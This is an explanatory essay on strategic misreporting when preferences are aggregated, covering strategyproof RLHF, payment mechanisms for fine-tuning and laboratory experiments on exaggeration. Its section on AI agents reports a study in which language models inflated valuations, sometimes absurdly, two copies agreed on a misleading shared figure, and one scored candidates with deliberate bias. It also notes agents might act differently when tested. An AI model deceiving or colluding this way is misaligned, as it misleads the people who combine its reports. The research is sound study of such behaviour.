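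Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any fully strategyproof training method achieves, in the worst case, only 1/k of the best possible total value, or 1 percent with 100 labellers. They treat each possible answer as a candidate in an election, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out almost every method except dictatorship by one labeller. If the dictator's favourite answer is worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to anyone else, while another answer is worth nearly 1 to everyone, the method achieves a total value of about 1 instead of nearly k.

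Choosing at random doesn't avoid this loss. Suppose each of k labellers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that labeller and almost nothing to the others, but all of them like the same second choice nearly as much as their favourite. Picking a random labeller's favourite gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would give nearly k. These are worst cases, and labellers who mostly agree would lose far less. Even so, a developer who wants both honest feedback and good answers has to assume something about what people want.

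### A median of separately fitted rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that does this, called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a person's choices most likely.) It works as follows:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeller's comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each set, wide enough that it probably contains the weights the labeller reported.
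3. Take the median of each weight across labellers, for every combination of weights within those margins.
4. Score each way of training the model by its worst result over all these medians, and choose the one with the best score.

Using the median gives labellers a reason to be honest if the developer can adjust each feature of the model's answers without affecting the others. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one, so each feature is in effect decided by a separate majority vote. The median weight for semicolons stays at 0 whatever weight the eleventh labeller claims.

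If the developer knew each reported weight exactly, the method would be strategyproof. Because it has to estimate the weights, a labeller can sometimes gain from errors that move a median across zero. With n comparisons per labeller, d features and k labellers, the gain is probably no more than

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here δ is the chance that the limit fails. The number κ is larger when the labeller's comparisons provide little information about some of the models the developer might choose. If each labeller makes four times as many comparisons, the limit falls by half.

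Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a limit on how far the chosen model falls short of the one with the highest average value. One part of the limit comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of labellers. The other part comes from estimation errors and grows roughly in proportion to k/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. Doubling the number of labellers therefore requires about four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part steady, or eight times as many in total. This could be expensive for a developer who pays for every comparison.

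The part that shrinks as labellers join depends on a further assumption. The proof treats labellers' weights as independent draws from a distribution in which extreme values are rare, and concludes that the median approaches the average as the number of labellers grows. That fails if the distribution is lopsided. Suppose 60 percent of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40 percent give it a weight of 5. The average is 1.4, but with many labellers the median is −1, and adding more doesn't close the gap. The method would remove the feature even though the group values it overall. The welfare guarantee is therefore convincing only where the median weight is close to the average.

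The independence of features is also a strong assumption. For example, a developer can't easily make answers more thorough without making them longer. When preferences or outcomes are linked in this way, taking a separate median on each issue can reward lying, as it did with the bridge and the road. The method also requires a record of which labeller made each comparison, and enough comparisons from each labeller to fit their weights separately. These conditions are easier to meet with a small panel of committed labellers than with a large crowd who each rate a few answers.

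### Polarised reward models and payments

Some parties may be able to submit a complete reward model instead of a set of comparisons. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers departments of a company, or hospitals in the same city, that share the cost of training one language model. Each group reports its size and a score for every possible answer. The scores can't be negative, and they either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1. The developer chooses the model that maximizes the total value to all the groups' members minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

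Without payments, almost every group has a reason to polarise its scores. A group that scores its least favourite answer above zero can gain by lowering that score, whatever the other groups report. If the scores must add up to 1, it raises its favourite answer's score by the same amount. The trained model then gives the unwanted answer less often. A group that values every answer equally has no reason to lie. Sun and colleagues prove that a group whose lowest score is already zero can gain from other lies, under conditions that they expect to hold in most cases.

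Pivotal payments that also take the penalty into account make honesty the best strategy for reporting both scores and group size. To calculate a group's payment, the developer trains another model without that group's reports. No honest group ends up worse off than if it got nothing and paid nothing. For the common penalties that Sun and colleagues examine, any other payment scheme that makes honesty the best strategy can differ only by adding an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

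They tested the scheme in several simulations. In an artificial one with five groups and ten possible answers, one group raised its highest score and lowered its lowest by the same amount. Over 100,000 random cases, a shift of 0.1 increased the value the group got from the model by an average of 0.018. After payments, the group ended up 0.0056 worse off than if it had reported its scores honestly. For comparison, the average score in this simulation was 0.1.

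Another experiment used Llama-2 7B, a small language model, with one group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted humorous ones. A second version set the faithfulness of summaries against their general quality. The groups' sizes were in the ratio 3 to 7, 5 to 5 or 7 to 3. A group got more value from the model by exaggerating its size or polarising its scores, but once it had to pay, honesty was best in every case.

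Three further cases involve groups that value helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. In the table, each arrow goes from the result when the helpfulness group (listed first) reports honestly to the result when it lies.

| True group sizes | Lie by the first group | Value to that group | Value after payment | Total value to all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 and 1 | Claims 1.5 times its size | 2.66 → 3.00 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 3.08 → 3.00 |
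| 4, 5 and 3 | Claims twice its size | 1.05 → 3.54 | 0.43 → −1.83 | 6.94 → 4.68 |
| 3, 1 and 4 | Polarises its scores | 0.79 → 2.66 | 0.79 → −1.04 | 5.37 → 3.54 |

In the middle row, the group that lies gains 2.49, and the other two groups lose a combined 4.75. Smaller lies sometimes had no effect. The group of 4 gained nothing by claiming to be 1.5 times its actual size, partly because Sun and colleagues chose from a limited set of blended models to save computing time.

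These experiments confirm that the incentives exist in real language models, but all the lies were generated by a program. They don't show whether a hospital would find a profitable lie or trust the payments enough to stop looking for one. Two groups could also make the payments ineffective by exaggerating together, as the two housemates did.

Calculating the payments exactly takes an extra training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two approximations that need less computation. The developer can compare the final model with versions saved during training, which takes almost no extra computation but no longer guarantees honesty. Alternatively, it can run the extra training for a shorter time, which preserves the guarantee but may mean paying some groups instead of charging them. Errors in measuring the scores matter less, because if no score is off by more than ε, a group with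 w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its scores.

### Whether labellers would lie in practice

All of these results assume that labellers know roughly how the developer uses their feedback, care about the final model and have enough influence to change it. A contractor who compares answers for an hourly wage may meet none of these conditions.

**Knowledge of the rule.** A labeller who sees two answers at a time doesn't know what others chose, which answers they compared or how the developer will combine the results. The labellers in the example with A, B and C needed to know that B was their favourite's main rival. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) suggests showing labellers how the current model behaves while they give feedback, because their feedback is more useful when they understand what the model can do. The paper notes that this may also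 show them how their preferences influence training. That could help strategic labellers influence the result, as well as making honest labellers more accurate.

People who never use the model have little reason to steer it, although they may have other reasons to misreport their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that labellers may be inattentive or ideologically motivated as well as strategic. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) models workers who misreport to gain payment or long-term influence over the system. A worker whose pay depends on agreeing with others, for example, would probably report what they expect the majority to say instead of exaggerating their own preference.

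**Influence.** In the example with A, B and C, changing the winner took 21 of 100 labellers, and each one moved B's share of wins by only half a percentage point. With 10,000 labellers, it would take 2,001. But a developer may have very few comparisons on a narrow subject, such as a local tax dispute. If three people supplied all of them, each would have a third of the weight, and the reward model might apply their choices to many questions for which nobody had compared answers. A labeller who cares about one subject may have much more influence there than the total number of labellers suggests.

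There appears to be no documented case of people steering a deployed language model by strategically misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues raise the possibility that labellers might misreport to reinforce narratives they favour, but their proofs use invented labellers. The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a false comparison looks the same as a sincere one from a person with unusual tastes, and the developer usually has no independent record of what a labeller wanted.

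The assumptions fit the groups in Sun and colleagues' model much better than they fit an anonymous crowd. A hospital that trains a model with four others can read the rule in its contract, and its staff will use the model every day. If the hospitals are the same size, each supplies a fifth of the feedback and so has as much influence as each party in the running example.

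## Testing whether participants exaggerate

Researchers in a laboratory can know what each participant wants, unlike a developer who collects labellers' choices. They assign each participant an ideal point and pay more the closer the outcome is to it, so they can measure how far each participant's report is from their ideal point.

Louis and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 135 students at the University of Cyprus. The students played in groups of five for up to 80 rounds, with new groups and new ideal points each round. Each student reported a number from 1 to 100, and a computer took either the plain average, the average without the highest and lowest reports, or the median. Each student played under only one of these rules. Everyone could see the group's ideal points and current reports, and had a little over 20 seconds to revise their own report.

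| Rule | Average distance of the outcome from equilibrium | Average distance of the outcome from the truthful outcome | Average distance of a report from the ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.63 | 8.45 | 20.28 |
| One report dropped from each end | 6.30 | 9.41 | 19.53 |
| Median | 2.30 | 2.30 | 12.54 |

Louis and colleagues modelled the outcome under the two averaging rules as a mixture of the equilibrium and the truthful outcome, and the equilibrium got a weight of 77 percent. Most reports under these rules were at an end of the scale, but more were between the ends than the theory predicts. Dropping the highest and lowest reports hardly made people more honest, and the difference (20.28 versus 19.53) was not statistically significant.

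Larger groups behave in much the same way. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, had 168 students in Milan play 25 rounds in groups of 21. The students had ideal points between 0 and 20, and the outcome was the average of their reports. In equilibrium, everyone below 10 reports 0 and everyone above 10 reports 20. About 44 percent of the reports matched this prediction exactly, and about 9 percent were exactly honest. These figures leave out students at 0, 10 and 20, whose honest and strategic reports are the same. Counting reports within 1 point raises the shares to about 49 and 15 percent, which still leaves more than a third of reports neither honest nor fully exaggerated.

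In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (2021), Puppe and Rollmann had 120 participants in Karlsruhe divide 100 units among three projects in groups of five. For half of the participants, the group's allocation was the average of its members' reports. Of their reports, 36 percent matched the equilibrium, another 13 percent came close, and only about 6 percent were honest. Puppe and Rollmann say their findings agree with *Strategy versus Sincerity in Mean Voting* (2011), an earlier experiment by Marchese and Montefiori in which people voted on a single number.

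All these participants were paid to care about numbers a computer had assigned them, so they had little reason to feel bad about misreporting. People may show more restraint when others can see and judge their reports, as the freeski judges seem to have.

### Who stays honest under an average

Students near the centre of the scale exaggerated least in De Sinopoli and colleagues' experiment. When everyone knew how the ideal points were distributed, students whose ideal point was within 3 points of an end of the scale reported that end 58 percent of the time. The figure was 44 percent for those a little further in and 23 percent for those within 2 points of the centre.

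The students near the centre didn't expect a different outcome from the others. De Sinopoli and colleagues asked students to guess the average of everyone else's reports, and the guesses didn't seem to depend on the student's own position. The researchers suggest that students near the centre may have lost less money by not exaggerating. But if everyone else plays the equilibrium, the student at 9 loses about 0.43 points by reporting honestly, while the student at 1 loses only about 0.05. A simpler explanation is that reporting 0 is a much bigger lie for someone who wants 9 than for someone who wants 1.

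People also exaggerate less effectively when the best report is hard to work out. In most of Puppe and Rollmann's cases, participants did best by asking for the whole budget to go to the project they most wanted to fund. But in one group, a participant who wanted to divide the budget 30/15/55 did best by asking for 100/0/0, because three others were already asking for everything for the third project and the first was getting too little. Only 11 percent of reports in that group matched the equilibrium, and people's reports stayed closer to the budgets they wanted.

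### What experience and information change

People quickly learn to exaggerate once they can see the results. De Sinopoli and colleagues gave students no feedback in the first five rounds, and only about a quarter of reports were fully strategic. The students then played three sets of five rounds in which they saw each outcome and kept the same ideal point throughout each set. The table shows the share of fully strategic reports among students who didn't know how the others' ideal points were distributed.

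| Set of rounds with feedback | First two rounds | Last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 51% |
| Second | 39% | 60% |
| Third | 46% | 58% |

The share dropped at the start of each new set, when students got a new ideal point. Some had apparently learned what to report for one ideal point without understanding the rule. In a final set of rounds, where students got a new ideal point every round, they still exaggerated much more than they had before receiving any feedback.

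Puppe and Rollmann found an even faster change. Under the average, 21 percent of reports were honest in the first round and 2 percent in the fifth, although participants knew nothing about the others' preferences. They could still work out the sum of the others' reports from the last outcome and their own last report. From the second round on, about 47 percent of reports were the best reply to the others' reports in the previous round.

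Knowing what others want seems to matter less than seeing outcomes. In De Sinopoli and colleagues' experiment, 44 percent of reports were fully strategic whether or not students knew how the ideal points were distributed. This makes sense because in both cases a student with an ideal point below 10 did best by reporting 0. In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, participants played the equilibrium more often and reported honestly less often once they knew everyone's preferred budget. But they always played those rounds last, so practice may explain some of the change.

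Training may also help people exaggerate. In De Sinopoli and colleagues' experiment, students who had taken a course in game theory were more likely to report an extreme. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that new users will stay honest, especially if they can ask someone how the rule works.

### Honesty under a median

A median removes the reward for exaggerating, but it doesn't make most people report exactly what they want. When De Sinopoli and colleagues had another 84 students play the same game with a median, only about 20 percent of reports were exactly honest, twice the share under the average. The share didn't rise with practice. Most of the dishonest reports were on the same side of the previous outcome as the student's ideal point, so they would have done no harm if the outcome had stayed where it was.

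When the outcome is the median report, the people whose reports matter most may still be honest. In Louis and colleagues' experiment, the member of each group with the middle ideal point reported a number less than 3 points from it on average. The two members with the highest and lowest ideal points were off by nearly 19 points, about as much as under the plain average. Their exaggeration rarely changed the median, so the outcome stayed close to what truthful reports would have produced.

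The outcome was less stable in the Milan experiment, where it changed from round to round instead of settling at 10. This may be because the students in Cyprus could see the current reports and correct their own before time ran out. In Milan, students saw the outcome only after everyone had reported, so they couldn't revise a report that turned out to matter. An AI that uses a median might get better results by telling people when their report could decide the outcome.

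Puppe and Rollmann's participants also behaved differently when their reports could influence the outcome. The other half used the scaled median, which takes the median for each project and then adjusts the total to 100. About 19 percent of their reports were honest. When participants knew everyone's preferred budget, the share of honest reports was 42 percent among those who could influence the outcome and 19 percent among the rest. Some participants later wrote that when preferences were private, they had misreported to irritate the others.

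The scaled median can reward a lie. In one group in the experiment, a participant wanted 20/20/60 and would have got 12.5/12.5/75 if everyone had been honest. By reporting 35/35/30 instead, they could have got 20/20/60. This lie is hard to find because the participant has to ask for less money for their favourite project. None of the people in this position, or in a similar one in another group, told the best lie. A computer could find it easily, so this result is less reassuring if people use AI agents to report for them.

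Participants also earned more under the scaled median, averaging 39 points per round compared with 33 under the average rule. Puppe and Rollmann had chosen cases where the main equilibrium outcome was the same under both rules, so the difference came from how people behaved. The difference might not be the same for groups with different preferences.

### AI agents that report for their users

An AI agent that negotiates for someone may exaggerate on their behalf. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested this with six language models. Two copies of the same model had to split 100 tokens, and each knew how much the tokens were worth to it but not to the other. They talked for three rounds, then each stated a valuation. If one stated a and the other stated b, the first got

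100 × a / (a + b)

tokens. This isn't an average, but it also rewards exaggeration. If the true values are 1 and 80, honest agents get about 1 and 99 tokens. If the first agent states 80 instead, they get 50 each.

Zaman and colleagues counted a report as a lie if it was more than 10 percent above the true value. The overall rate in the table covers every combination of instructions, penalties and true values. The last column shows how many of the lies were more than 200 points above the true value, which was never higher than 100.

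| Model | Reports that were lies | Lies of more than 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.5% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.9% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | More than 11.9% | 76% |
| Grok 4 | More than 11.9% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | More than 11.9% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | More than 11.9% | 100% |

Llama and Claude mostly told small lies, such as stating 11 when the true value was 10. The other four often stated numbers far above any possible true value, sometimes reaching the limit of one trillion when their instructions allowed misrepresentation. Without a meaningful upper limit, a single agent that exaggerates this much gets almost everything from an honest one. (The paper's list of settings gives the identifiers gpt-5 and deepseek-v3.2 for the models it calls GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it isn't clear which versions took part.)

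Some of these lies were not attempts to deceive the other agent. In one conversation, two copies of Claude had true values of 1 and 80. The agent at 1 asked for an equal split, and the agent at 80 suggested they both state 80. They did, and Zaman and colleagues counted the first agent's report as a lie of 79 points. The agents had openly agreed on what to state, but an AI that collects only the final numbers would still have been misled about how much each side cared.

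Instructions made a difference. Zaman and colleagues tried five versions:

- a requirement to state the true value
- a goal of reaching an agreement
- no extra instruction
- a goal of maximising the agent's own payoff
- permission to misrepresent the value

When the instructions required honesty, every model lied less than 5 percent of the time. But users usually write their agents' instructions, and a user who wants more tokens has no reason to require honesty.

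Penalties had a larger effect than instructions. The agents faced an expected penalty of 0, 80 or 250 points for misstating their value. Zaman and colleagues chose 80 so that lying would roughly break even when the true values were furthest apart, and 250 so that it would never pay. At 250, five of the models almost stopped lying. Llama hardly changed, which may be because it was the only one that didn't work through the problem before answering. On the study's measure of sensitivity, the effect of penalties averaged 0.250 and the effect of instructions 0.112. (One caption in the paper suggests that instructions mattered more, but the reported figures and a further test with reworded instructions both show the opposite.)

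A designer can use such a penalty only where the AI can check a report. For example, an AI could check how many members an association has or how much electricity a department used. It can't check whether someone really wants an office at 19 degrees, so it has no basis for applying the penalty.

In another task, a model joined a committee with four other AI evaluators and had a private connection to one of the candidates. When its instructions permitted bias, Gemini gave that candidate 20 out of 20 and equally good candidates 0 on every criterion. This is the same kind of exaggeration as giving one restaurant 10 and another 0. Zaman and colleagues had doubled the scale from 10 points to 20, hoping that more room would make ratings less extreme, but Gemini still used the ends.

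A model's behaviour in one task is a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of five tasks, and the average correlation between the rankings was 0.055. Claude's low rate of overstatement when splitting tokens is therefore weak evidence about how honestly it would report a user's preferred temperature.

### A test procedure

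A designer can test for exaggeration by looking for signs of it in reports from real users, whose true preferences are unknown, or by running a trial with assigned ideal points, as the laboratory researchers did.

**Many reports at the ends of the scale can be a sign of exaggeration.** When the AI averages the reports, even partial exaggeration can put close to half of them there. But people who sincerely want an extreme outcome also report it, so reports of 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100 might all be honest.

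People may be exaggerating even if their reports don't pile up at the ends of the scale, since many exaggerate only part of the way. People who agree with each other may not need to report an extreme to get their way. For example, the four parties at 40 could get the result they want by each reporting 25.

A designer can separate sincere extremists from exaggerators by extending the scale. Suppose an office AI accepts temperature requests from 16 to 26 degrees, and many people ask for 26. If the designer raises the limit to 28, people who really want 26 should keep asking for it, while exaggerators will tend to move to 28. A few of those who move may have wanted 28 before, so the designer should also compare their requests with the temperatures they choose when alone in a room.

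The designer can test for exaggeration by randomly assigning people to a group whose reports are combined by an average or one whose reports are combined by a median, and explaining to each group how its rule works. Sincere extremists should be about equally common in both groups, so if reports are clearly more extreme under the average, at least some people are exaggerating.

This comparison will probably underestimate the exaggeration if the designer treats the median reports as honest, because people also misreport under a median. In Louis and colleagues' experiment, reports were about 20 points from the truth when the average was used and about 13 points from it when the median was used.

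Random dictatorship, in which the AI carries out one randomly chosen person's report, might be a better benchmark because anyone who misreports risks having that report carried out. Under a median, most people can misreport without getting a worse outcome. The experiments described here didn't test random dictatorship, which is suitable only for low-stakes decisions.

**A trial is more useful when the truthful outcome and the equilibrium are far apart.** The running example would be a poor choice because the truthful average is 39 and the equilibrium is 40. De Sinopoli and colleagues' groups have the same problem when the ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 20, because both outcomes are 10. The study's evidence of exaggeration comes from the individual reports.

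Ideal points of 0, 5, 10, 45 and 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 work better. If everyone is honest, the average is 22. In equilibrium, the three low parties report 0, the two high parties report 100, and the average is 40. The designer can then calculate how far the outcome has moved from one to the other:

(outcome − truthful outcome) / (equilibrium outcome − truthful outcome)

An outcome of 36 gives 14/18, or about 78 percent, which would be close to the 77 percent weight that Louis and colleagues found for the equilibrium.

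The designer should also look at each report, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. The same kind of formula works if the participant's ideal point replaces the truthful outcome and their best reply replaces the equilibrium. For example, if the participant at 45 reports 80 when the best reply is 100, they have gone 35/55, or 64 percent, of the way. The designer has to leave out the participant at 0, because their honest report and best reply are both 0.

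Comparing only the outcomes with the equilibrium would have been misleading in Puppe and Rollmann's experiment. When the outcome was the average of the reports, 36 percent of individual reports matched the equilibrium, but only 3 percent of outcomes did, because one person's mistake is enough to change the average.

**The designer should repeat the test after participants have had time to learn the rule.** The laboratory results suggest running at least five rounds with feedback and giving the most weight to the last ones. The designer should then give participants new ideal points. If exaggeration drops sharply and has to build up again, participants have learned what works from one position but may not understand the rule. If it stays high, they probably understand the rule and are likely to exaggerate in new disputes too.

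The number of groups matters more than the number of reports, because people in a group react to the same outcomes. Puppe and Rollmann collected 2,880 reports but treated them as coming from 24 independent groups. A designer who watches one office for a month may collect hundreds of reports from only one group.

If people will use AI agents to report for them, the designer should test those agents separately, with instructions that users are likely to write, such as "get the temperature as close to 20 as you can." Versions with and without a requirement to be honest are worth including, each worded in a few different ways. Because a model's behaviour varies so much between tasks, the trial should use the same rule and scale as the real system. The designer should repeat the trial whenever the model changes.

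Agents may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. Zaman and colleagues did not measure whether this affected their results. After launch, the designer should therefore compare the agents' reports with those from the trial, and check whether agents ask for more extreme outcomes than people who report for themselves.
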